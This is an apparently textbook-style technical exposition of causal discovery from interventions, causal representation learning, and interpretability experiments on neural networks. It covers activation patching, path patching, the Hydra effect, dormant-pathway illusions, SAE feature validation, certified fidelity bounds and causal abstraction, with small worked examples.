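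If an experiment randomises V but not W, and W responds, then V affects W. If W doesn't respond, either W affects V or neither affects the other. To tell these apart, the experimenter must randomise W but not V, or leave both alone and see whether they are statistically dependent. An experiment that randomises both provides no information about whether one affects the other.

When each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal structure among N variables, provided N is more than two. No sequence of such experiments can guarantee doing so in fewer. The remaining variable does not need to be randomised, because the experiments on the others show whether it is connected to a given neighbour.

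Randomising many variables at once, independently of each other, reduces the number of experiments needed to about log₂(N) + 1. With eight variables numbered in binary from 000 to 111, the first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of them. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so none of them can detect an arrow into it. A fourth experiment, which only observes the variables, makes such arrows detectable.

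*Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) gives the exact number of experiments needed for N variables as log₂(N), rounded down, plus one. Seven variables therefore need 3 experiments, and 100 variables need 7, compared with 99 when randomising one at a time. If an experimenter can randomise only a limited number of variables together, the number of experiments is between these two figures. Sixteen variables need 5 experiments without a limit, 7 when randomising at most four at a time, and 15 when randomising one at a time.

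These results assume faithfulness, no feedback, no hidden common causes and no bias in which cases enter the data. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions and studies random graphs with randomly chosen intervention targets, rather than the worst-case graph. It requires only that setting one variable noticeably shifts another exactly when a directed path leads from the first to the second. This can hold even with hidden common causes, because setting a variable removes their influence on it.

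In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows that point the wrong way falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of variables. In sparse graphs, the paper proves only that the expected share stays below a constant, though the share varies less from one graph to another as the graphs grow.

Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that each experiment reveals the independences exactly, which would take unlimited data. Castelletti and Consonni (2022), in *Bayesian sample size determination for causal discovery*, note that work on choosing targets mostly leaves out how many cases each experiment needs. For each undirected edge, they compare how well two graphs, one for each direction, predict the experimental data. Before the experiment, they calculate the smallest sample size that is likely enough to give strong evidence for the right graph. If the effects are weak, each of the seven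 experiments may therefore need many cases.

### Soft interventions and unknown targets

Hosing the ground is a hard intervention, because whether the ground is wet no longer depends on rain. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, and it can also reveal causal direction. For instance, better drainage might lower the probability that rain wets the ground from 0.9 to 0.6. Wet mornings would fall from 26% to 20%, while rain would stay at 20%. If wet ground caused rain, the same fall in wet mornings would reduce rain to about 16%.

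According to *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025), the condition for two graphs to be equivalent is the same for hard and soft interventions as long as purely observational data are also available. This no longer holds when there are hidden common causes, because a soft intervention leaves the hidden cause's influence on the target in place, whereas a hard one removes it. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) gives a case in which only the hard intervention distinguishes the candidate graphs.

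Sometimes nobody knows which variable an intervention affected. Suppose that in a second year it rains on half of all mornings, for unknown reasons, and rain wets the ground as before. The two networks describe the change like this:

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → wet: P(rain) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Rain → wet: P(wet given rain), P(wet given no rain) | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Wet → rain: P(wet) | 0.26 | 0.50 |
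| Wet → rain: P(rain given wet), P(rain given dry) | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.10 |

The unknown event changed one number if the arrow runs from rain to ground, but all three if it runs the other way. This favours the first arrow only if the event is unlikely to have changed several things at once.

*Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) builds that preference into its method by learning the targets along with the graph and penalising both extra targets and extra arrows. Its theorem requires one dataset known to be observational. How much less can be identified when the targets are unknown depends on the assumptions. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) proves that, under its assumptions, the equivalence class is no larger than with known targets. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated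 Targets* (2016) gives an example in which the data identify the structure only if the target is known.

### Speed of adaptation as a test of direction

The same asymmetry suggests a test for models that learn from data. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) fits two models to a pair of variables A and B, where A causes B and each has N possible values. One model consists of P(A) and P(B | A), the other of P(B) and P(A | B). The two models predict equally well when trained on the same data.

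Bengio and colleagues then changed P(A), left P(B | A) alone, and trained both models on new examples. The causal model has to relearn only the N − 1 numbers that describe A (9 when N = 10), while the reversed model has to relearn all N² − 1 of its numbers (99 when N = 10).

They repeated this 10,000 times with N = 10, and the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually vanished, since with enough new data both models fit perfectly. They also had a program keep a running belief p that A causes B. After each short batch of data from a changed distribution, it adjusts p in the direction of

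P(A causes B | new data) − p

where the first term depends on how well each model predicted the new examples while it was still learning. Starting from 0.5, the belief approached 1 within 500 batches. The program never receives any information about what the intervention was.

In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) found that counting parameters does not fully explain the result. The standard guarantees for this kind of training usually depend on the squared distance between the old and new parameters, not on how many parameters have to change. Le Priol and colleagues proved that when the intervention is on the cause, this distance is at least K times larger for the reversed model, where K is the number of values each variable can take.

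When the intervention is on the effect, the reversed model can be closer. The rain example shows how, if each model stores its probabilities as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). These are the sums of the squared changes:

| Change | Rain → wet | Wet → rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on half of all mornings | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| A hose decides, and wets the ground on half of all mornings | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| A hose decides, and wets the ground on 99% of mornings | 51.9 | 41.5 |

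In the last row, the causal model requires large changes to both P(wet | rain) and P(wet | no rain), bringing them to 0.99. The reversed model requires only one change that large, to P(wet), so the test would tend to pick the wrong causal direction.

Experiments with K = 20 agreed with the theory. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the causal model's probabilities uniformly at random, as Bengio and colleagues had done, the causal model did better than the anticausal model after interventions on the cause and worse after interventions on the effect. It did better on average over an equal mix of the two. When they instead drew the probabilities in a way designed to leave no trace of direction in the observational data, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause and no consistent advantage after interventions on the effect.

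The fault is in the speed test, not the experiment. The hose makes rain and wet ground independent without changing how often it rains, so anyone who knew the hose had been used could tell the causal direction immediately.

### When the variables themselves must be learned

So far the variables have been given, but a camera records pixels, not "rain" or "wet ground". Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables, and sometimes the arrows between them, from data that mixes them together.

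No method can recover such variables exactly, because nothing in the data fixes their order or units. The usual goal, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines it, is that each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable:

learned variable j = ψⱼ(true variable π(j))

Here π is a permutation, so the variables may be recovered in any order, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. If each ψⱼ only multiplies by a constant, the variables are recovered up to permutation and scaling. Under a weaker result, only groups of variables can be recovered, and the variables within each group remain mixed.

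Interventions help here too, and hard ones now have a clear advantage over soft ones. Suppose Z₁ causes Z₂, and a program has learned Z₁ correctly but has learned Z₂ + Z₁ in place of Z₂. A soft intervention on Z₂ may not expose the mistake, because it changes how Z₂ depends on Z₁ without removing the dependence, and the same is true of Z₂ + Z₁. A hard intervention does expose it, because it makes Z₂ independent of Z₁ while Z₂ + Z₁ remains correlated with Z₁.

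*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports a result by Squires and colleagues that, for variables with linear effects and linear mixing, one hard intervention on each variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to identify the variables and their graph. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) describes a weaker case in which each variable remains mixed with its parents. The graph is then known only up to its transitive closure, so Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ cannot be distinguished from the same graph with an additional arrow from Z₁ to Z₃.

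An experiment may also intervene on several variables at once, with the targets unknown. For linear mixing, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) cites a proof that suitable hard interventions still identify the graph, along with the variables up to permutation and scaling, while soft ones leave each variable mixed with its ancestors. If every experiment targets a single variable, it can be enough to know which experiments share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabeling.

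Other results allow nonlinear mixing. *Concept Modulation Models* lists one by Buchholz and colleagues that requires linear Gaussian relations between the hidden variables but doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions target. It also lists one by Brehmer and colleagues that uses pairs of observations from before and after an intervention.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

A method for language models also uses paired data. An ordinary SAE isn't guaranteed to learn the right features, and one feature may combine several concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, instead train an autoencoder on the difference between a model's activations on two texts. In one pair, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the shape and the object are the same, so they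 drop out of the difference, leaving three concepts.

The autoencoder has to reconstruct each difference from as few features as possible, which favours the correct features. Suppose the true concepts are language and gender, but the learned features are their sum and their difference. Two texts that differ only in language would then differ in both learned features, but in only one of the correct features.

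Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the changing concepts up to permutation and scaling, under these assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The changing concepts have distinct effects on the activations, so there can't be more of them than the activations have dimensions.
- No concept changes only when another one does, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

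They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, using a score that reaches 1 when each feature matches one labelled concept. On a small dataset with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a published set of SAEs. Its lead was smaller on more realistic data, at 0.76 against 0.74 on questions about truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 on refusals. A simple classifier trained with the labels scored 0.90 on refusals, so the activations held more information about refusal than the unsupervised features captured.

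The theorem also requires as many features as there are changing concepts, a number that nobody knows for ordinary text. The experiments used one feature per activation dimension, and Joshi and colleagues found that the match with the true concepts gets substantially worse when there are too many features. Even a perfect result would supply only the variables, because the method allows concepts to be correlated but does not estimate causal links between them.

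In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues get a similar guarantee from a language model's behaviour. They group prompts by the response each one produces, and assume that for every concept there are two groups that differ only in that concept. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be verified in their case study, which is also about refusals.

### Learning arrows from pixels

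*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these steps in simulated scenes of dominoes, gears and other objects. A network trained on labelled images estimates the variables, such as the tilt of each domino, so only the causal graph has to be discovered.

Their program first intervenes to calibrate the readings. If it tilts a domino 20 degrees, the reading should correspond to 20 degrees. Next it runs PC-type independence tests on undisturbed scenes, which gives a graph with some edges undirected. It then repeatedly intervenes on the variable with the most undirected edges. It draws an arrow from that variable to a neighbour if the neighbour's reading is clearly correlated with the variable when the program sets the variable, and the correlation is clearly weaker when it sets the neighbour instead. It uses Meek's rules to direct further edges where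 possible. When the budget for interventions runs out, any edge without enough evidence stays undirected.

A controlled test with dominoes compared interventions with additional observations. The program recovered the true graph with either 1,800 or 3,600 extra records from interventions. With the same number of extra observations, it left six edges undirected, as expected from the theory of equivalence classes. Choosing intervention targets by their undirected edges did not reduce the number of records needed compared with taking the variables in turn.

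On six of a wider set of eight tasks, the program made fewer errors in the graph than two earlier systems. It made no errors on two of those six, one with colliding dominoes and one with a robot picking up objects. One of the earlier systems did better on the tasks with a balance and a set of gears. It made four errors on the balance and five on the gears, while the program made six and seven. Ding and colleagues list several ways recovery can fail even with interventions. The program may misread the images, the first round of tests may miss an edge, and a weak correlation does not rule out a nonlinear effect.

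## Interventions inside a trained network

The domino program had to estimate its variables from images and could make only a limited number of interventions. Researchers studying a trained network can read every activation exactly and intervene as often as they like, and they already know from the order of the layers which way an arrow could point. Experiments show which of the possible arrows correspond to actual effects, how large those effects are, and on which inputs they occur.

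### What the experimenter replaces and measures

In an ablation, the experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces one activation with another value and lets the later layers compute as usual. The effect is the difference between the resulting output and the output of a normal run. The new value can be zero, the activation's average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on some other input (resample ablation).

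In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it in three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. Store the activation of interest.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of its own.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation matters for recalling where landmarks are. A shift in the odds between the two answers is also evidence, even if the model still answers "Rome". A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. A common measure is therefore how much the patch changes the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". In work on causal abstraction, the same replacement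 is called an interchange intervention.

Overwriting an activation changes the input of every later unit that uses it. In path patching, the experimenter passes the new value to only one chosen later unit, passes the old value to all the others, and again measures the change in the output.

### Total and direct effects

A network with one input x and four simple steps shows how much the choice of method matters:

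A := x

B := 2A

C := max(0, A − 3)

Y := A + B − 4C

Suppose we run two experiments, each replacing A with its value from another run. In the first, the input is 1 and the new value of A comes from a run on input 2. In the second, the input is 5 and the new value comes from a run on input 4.

| Which units receive the new A | Y on input 1 | Y on input 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (undisturbed run) | 3 | 7 |
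| All of them | 6 | 8 |
| Only Y | 4 | 6 |
| Only B | 5 | 5 |
| Only C | 3 | 11 |

The total effect of the patch is the change when everything downstream responds, which is +3 on input 1 and +1 on input 5. The direct effect is the change when B and C keep their old values, which is +1 on input 1 and −1 on input 5. The last two rows are path patches. The route through C contributes nothing on input 1 but +4 on input 5, where it outweighs the other two routes. Measuring only the total effect on input 5 would miss three effects, each at least as large as the total, that nearly cancel.

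McGrath and colleagues point out that in a language model, only activations at the last token position can affect the next-token logits directly. Effects from earlier positions must pass through attention. They also refer to the "total effect" of an activation, which some work on circuits calls the "indirect effect" because it is part of the effect of the input.

A well-studied case is how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off as John hands some milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. As Makelov and colleagues recount, earlier researchers found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other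 name and copy it. The order of the layers would have allowed causal arrows from those four heads to every later component.

### Thinning out the graph

A causal graph of individual neurons has too many arrows to be useful. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, notes that intervening on single neurons links each one to all the neurons downstream, so the graph merely reproduces the architecture. A readable graph therefore requires either ignoring effects below a threshold or using variables with fewer strong connections.

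Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use both. Their variables are SAE features, together with error terms for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Patching each feature separately would take too long, so they estimate its effect from the slope of the output:

effect ≈ slope × (new value − old value)

This estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes. In the small network above, suppose the input is 1 and A is changed from 1 to 5. The slope at A = 1 is 3, so the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12, but Y only rises from 3 to 7. The slope is −1 above A = 3, and averaging it from A = 1 to A = 5 gives the correct answer, 1 × 4 = 4. For this reason, Marks and colleagues average the slope at ten points. They then drop every feature whose estimated effect is below one threshold and every arrow whose effect is below another.

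To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

share recovered = (score with circuit − score with nothing) / (score of full model − score with nothing)

This is called faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the causal discovery assumption of the same name. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents".

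In Pythia-70M, a small research model, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B the numbers were 500 and 50,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because an error term can hold a whole vector of information and still count as one node. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, whose features tend to respond to specific words. To get circuits small enough to interpret by hand, Marks and colleagues used 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, which recovered only 21% of the behaviour. Those circuits suggest a sensible algorithm in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past an intervening clause to the verb.

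Many weak effects that each fall below a threshold can add up to a large one. Sparsely connected transcoders avoid the need for a threshold by limiting connections during training. Each feature depends on a small set of earlier features, and a learned mask switches off all its other connections. This produces a replacement network with an exact graph. In an early trial on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as features gained more connections, but many features never became active. The replacement also reused the original model's attention patterns, so its graph doesn't show how those patterns arise. Even an exact graph of the replacement may differ from the original's mechanism, since the two networks can compute similar activations in different ways.

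Neurons may have been a better choice than these comparisons implied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons recover nearly all of the verb-agreement behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used each MLP's outputs, which are mixtures of its neurons. Switching to the neurons themselves was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap with SAE features. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours variables that line up with individual neurons.

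They estimated the effects on a simplified version of the model, with some of its nonlinear steps held fixed, but tested the resulting circuits by ablation in the original. The count covers only neurons, so it omits the attention layers that carry information along the sentence about whether the subject is singular or plural. But the drop from tens of thousands of neurons to hundreds shows how much the choice of variables and the method for ranking them affect how dense a causal graph looks. A missing arrow means only that the estimated effect fell below the cutoff.

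### Values that no input produces

Interventions can put a network into states that never occur otherwise. Let H₁ := max(0, x) and H₂ := max(0, −x), so at most one of them is above zero, and let a later unit be C := max(0, H₁ + H₂ − 4). For any input between −4 and 4, C is zero. If we run the network on −3 but patch in the value of H₁ from a run on 2, then H₁ is 2 and H₂ is 3, a combination that no input produces, and C rises to 1. C depends on H₁ in the network's equations, but H₁ has no effect on C in unpatched runs on inputs between −4 and 4.

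*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of intervention methods produce activations unlike the natural ones, and notes that some patching experiments multiply features by up to 15. Whether this matters depends on how the later layers respond. Without C, the same unnatural combination would be harmless.

Replacing an entire layer avoids the problem because the result is exactly the state from the other run, but the experiment then can't separate the effects of the layer's parts. Bleher instead proposes adjusting the input step by step until the chosen neurons become inactive, and recording which other neurons change significantly as it changes. Because this method changes only the input, each state along the way comes from an actual input.

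However, this gives up the main advantage of intervening. Bleher tried the method on a hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants. The links that appeared earliest ran in both directions between neurons of the first and second hidden layers, because the changed input affects both layers. These links are therefore associations, not effects. The method also found large structures in untrained networks. In one architecture, five of twelve were larger than the corresponding structure in the trained network.

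### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also make a real arrow look weak or absent. Suppose a network computes

A := x

B := 0.7 × max(0, x − A)

Y := A + B

On an input of 1, A is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1, so all of Y comes from A. Setting A to zero raises B to 0.7, so Y falls only to 0.7. The total effect on Y is −0.3, but the direct effect is −1. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.7, ablating A would leave Y unchanged.

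McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. It also made some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lower it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation.

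Earlier researchers had suspected that such backup behaviour came from dropout, which switches parts of a network off at random during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would reward backups.

The small total effect is correct, because removing A changes the output by only 0.3, but it is a poor measure of what A contributes in the undisturbed run. A program that prunes a graph by deleting anything with a small total effect could delete A, the only unit that was contributing. Measuring the direct effect, with B held at its old value, shows A's contribution. Ablating A and B together also shows that the output depends on them.

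### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's activations rather than the whole layer, because they expect concepts to correspond to directions. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with a network of three hidden units:

h₁ := x, h₂ := 0, h₃ := x

Y := 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network's output equals its input, and the signal passes through the unit h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output.

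Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has a different effect. A run on input 1 has hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a run on input 5 has hidden values (5, 0, 5). The runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but patching the first run from the second spreads the difference over h₁ and h₂. The patched values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output on input 5, even though h₃, which normally carries the signal, has not changed.

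They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it gives a desired output. They applied it to an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. These are the average reductions in the model's preference for the right name:

| What they patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
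| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

The disconnected part can't affect the output, but removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect, as expected under the dormant-pathway account. A direction learned in the running sum of all the layers' outputs passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% that fell only to 127.5% without its disconnected part.

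In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of this objection for the three-unit network. Rotating the network's axes makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal, and its input and output give no reason to prefer one set of axes. Makelov and colleagues argue, however, that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the running sum it adds to.

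The dispute is partly about what counts as a variable. The arithmetic of the three-unit network helps to separate that from the size of the effect. Patching along a direction of length 1 changes the output by

(how much the direction varies with x) × (how much it drives Y) × (new x − old x)

For h₃ the first two factors are 1 and 1, and for the mixed direction they are about 0.71 and 1.41, so both products are 1. Another direction has a product of 2.08 and moves the output more than twice as far as replacing all three units. A direction at right angles to it has a product of −1.08 and moves the output in the opposite direction.

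Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, in general, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the MLP layer would need an opposite effect of about 55 percentage points. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that a network uses two opposing signals like this, because their results suggest that such directions exist in many MLP layers.

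Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how the direction is trained. In a small model that judged movie reviews, a DAS direction just before the output moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole state did. DAS usually trains a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours directions that overshoot. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. The usual training also produced effects at places where replacing the whole state had no significant effect. A learned patch at such a place is evidence that the direction can change the output, but weak evidence that it does so on ordinary inputs.

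### SAE features that never activate

An SAE feature has a direction and a rule that determines when the feature is active, and two features can match in one but not the other. Researchers often judge SAEs by whether their directions match known ones. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this on a small artificial network that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal matched each known feature to the closest SAE direction, ignoring its sign, and checked whether the SAE feature became active when the known one was present. Ablating an SAE feature that stays at zero changes nothing.

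In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never activated, which is the 77% reported in the paper's abstract. But only one of those 17 passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, so the figure isn't evidence that most good matches are inert. In a more tightly controlled run, 3 of the 18 matches that passed the threshold were inert in the poor SAE, and 2 of 22 were inert in a good one.

The two failures in the good SAE are more surprising, because their similarity was above 0.999. The network had stored pairs of features as opposite directions on one axis. The SAE learned only one direction for each pair. Because its features can't take negative values, each one responded to one member of the pair and stayed at zero for the other.

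These SAE features still affected the output when Bal forced them to a negative value. In one case, this moved the intended output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Ablation and forcing therefore test different causal arrows. The arrow from the SAE feature to the output was present, but the arrow from the known feature to the SAE feature was missing.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven matched an SAE feature, even at a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven never activated. That is too few to estimate a rate. The results from the artificial network also come from only one training run per SAE.

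In much larger tests, many features do have effects, but the effects depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features in six language models for those that respond to a single word. Ablating these features lowered the logit of their word in 178 of the 208 layers tested across different models and SAEs.

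With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the damage was mostly temporary. In 96–98% of cases, the word's rank among possible next tokens returned to within a factor of two of its original value. Features from two other families did not show this redundancy. SAE families also differed when compared on the same language model, so a weak effect may reflect how the SAE was trained rather than what the language model does.

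### Certified interventional fidelity

All these experiments use a limited sample of inputs and interventions, so even a well-designed one gives only an estimate. Asiaee published a method in July 2026 for bounding the error. The experimenter first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, it is

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

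with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The clean score comes from the original prompt, and the corrupted score from an altered prompt into which the experimenter patches clean activations. The claim concerns the average recovery over all the stated inputs and interventions.

If someone fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard inequality puts the true average within

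√(log(2/0.05) / (2n))

of the observed one with 95% confidence. For 2,000 tests that is a margin of 0.03. But researchers usually look at the results as they arrive and stop when they seem convincing, which makes a lucky streak more likely to end up in the paper. A version of the bound that holds at every moment at once widens the margin to 0.07.

Asiaee gets a much narrower margin from a betting argument. For each candidate value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value in a game that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method rules out a value once the gambler reaches that multiple. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little, and in the GPT-2 Small experiments the margin was about 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

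For a circuit of 13 attention heads on the Mary and John task, the betting method certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, while the simpler bound needed 1,875. Testers using the method can also favor interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that they still apply to the original claim. Someone who tries many circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter bound, which they can get, for example, by dividing the 5% among all the candidates.

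The certificate holds only for the interventions the experimenter chose. Asiaee tested a simplified handwritten-digit recognition network that kept 256 of the original's 512 units in one layer. The simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those 256 units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

A high certified score also does not identify the mechanism. A circuit of three heads also reached 0.90, after 110 tests. Those heads copy the name in the last step, so restoring them can restore the answer regardless of which earlier heads they depend on. The score is capped at 1, so a patch that moves the output three times too far scores the same as a perfect one. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation and leaves open whether the proposed explanation captures the causal structure of interest.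 A patch that worked through a dormant pathway on every input could be certified just as quickly.

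## Testing a higher-level causal model by causal abstraction

Patching can show that a group of attention heads restores the right answer without showing what those heads compute. To describe the computation, a researcher proposes a high-level model, which is a small causal model of the algorithm that the network carries out. Its variables have meanings, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and are connected by arrows. For the proposal to be correct, the high-level model must be a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the model must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

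### What has to match

The high-level model and the network have different variables, so comparing them requires an alignment map. In the definition that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses, the map assigns each high-level variable its own group of units and translates the values of those units into a value of the variable. The map can leave out units that have no counterpart in the high-level model.

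Applied to every group at once, the map turns a state of the network into a state of the high-level model. It also translates interventions, because setting a whole group of units amounts to setting the variable they stand for. The requirement is that, for every intervention the map can translate,

map(state of the network after the intervention) = state of the high-level model after the translated intervention

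Intervening and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then intervening.

A high-level model can give the right output on every ordinary input and still fail this requirement. The following network returns the larger of two positive numbers:

H₁ := max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ := max(0, x₂ − x₁), H₃ := x₁ + x₂

Y := ½ × (H₁ + H₂ + H₃)

One simple high-level model has a single intermediate variable, W, which records whether x₁ is larger than x₂. The model outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise. Suppose we align W with H₁ and H₂ together, run the network on (10, 1), and replace H₁ and H₂ with their values from a run on (3, 1), which are 2 and 0. Because x₁ is larger in both runs, W does not change and the high-level model still returns 10. The network returns ½ × (2 + 0 + 11) = 6.5, because H₁ and H₂ also hold the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, which W does not record. Geiger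 and colleagues use this simplification as an example of abstraction, but it satisfies their condition only if nobody intervenes on H₁ and H₂.

Causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues with defining when two causal models with different variables consistently describe the same system. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added the idea of separate groups of low-level variables, and showed that two models can be consistent in Rubenstein's sense without such groups. Geiger and others applied the theory to neural networks in 2021. The 2025 paper extends it to variables spread over overlapping sets of units.

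### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, the source. The experimenter makes the corresponding replacement in the high-level model, whose variables have known values on both inputs, and compares the two models' outputs. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which activations represent which value of a high-level variable.

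The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Such a network might add x and y first, or y and z first, and its answers would be the same. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). Without any intervention, the output on the base is 6. After the swap, it depends on what the patched part holds:

| What the part holds | Its value on the source | Output after the swap |
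|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| z | 7 | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | any | 6 |

An output of 12 is evidence that the part holds x + y, but one swap can mislead. A network that computed 2x in this part and y + z − x elsewhere would also return 12, because x and y both rise by 3 between the two inputs. The source (4, 2, 7) distinguishes the two networks because the output is 6 + 3 = 9 if the part holds x + y, and 8 + 4 = 12 if it holds 2x.

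These swaps also define the rest of the alignment map. A set of activations that occurs on some input stands for the high-level variable's value on that input. The map is undefined for activations that no input produces. If two inputs produce the same activations but give the high-level variable different values, the proposed alignment is wrong.

In a small network, a researcher can check every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the earlier matching task (true if both pairs match or neither does), using shapes instead of binary inputs. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The network agrees with the intended algorithm on all of them.

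Larger networks require sampling and seldom match a simple model perfectly. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. What counts as a good score depends on the task, since guessing between two equally common answers gives 50%.

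### Distributed alignment search

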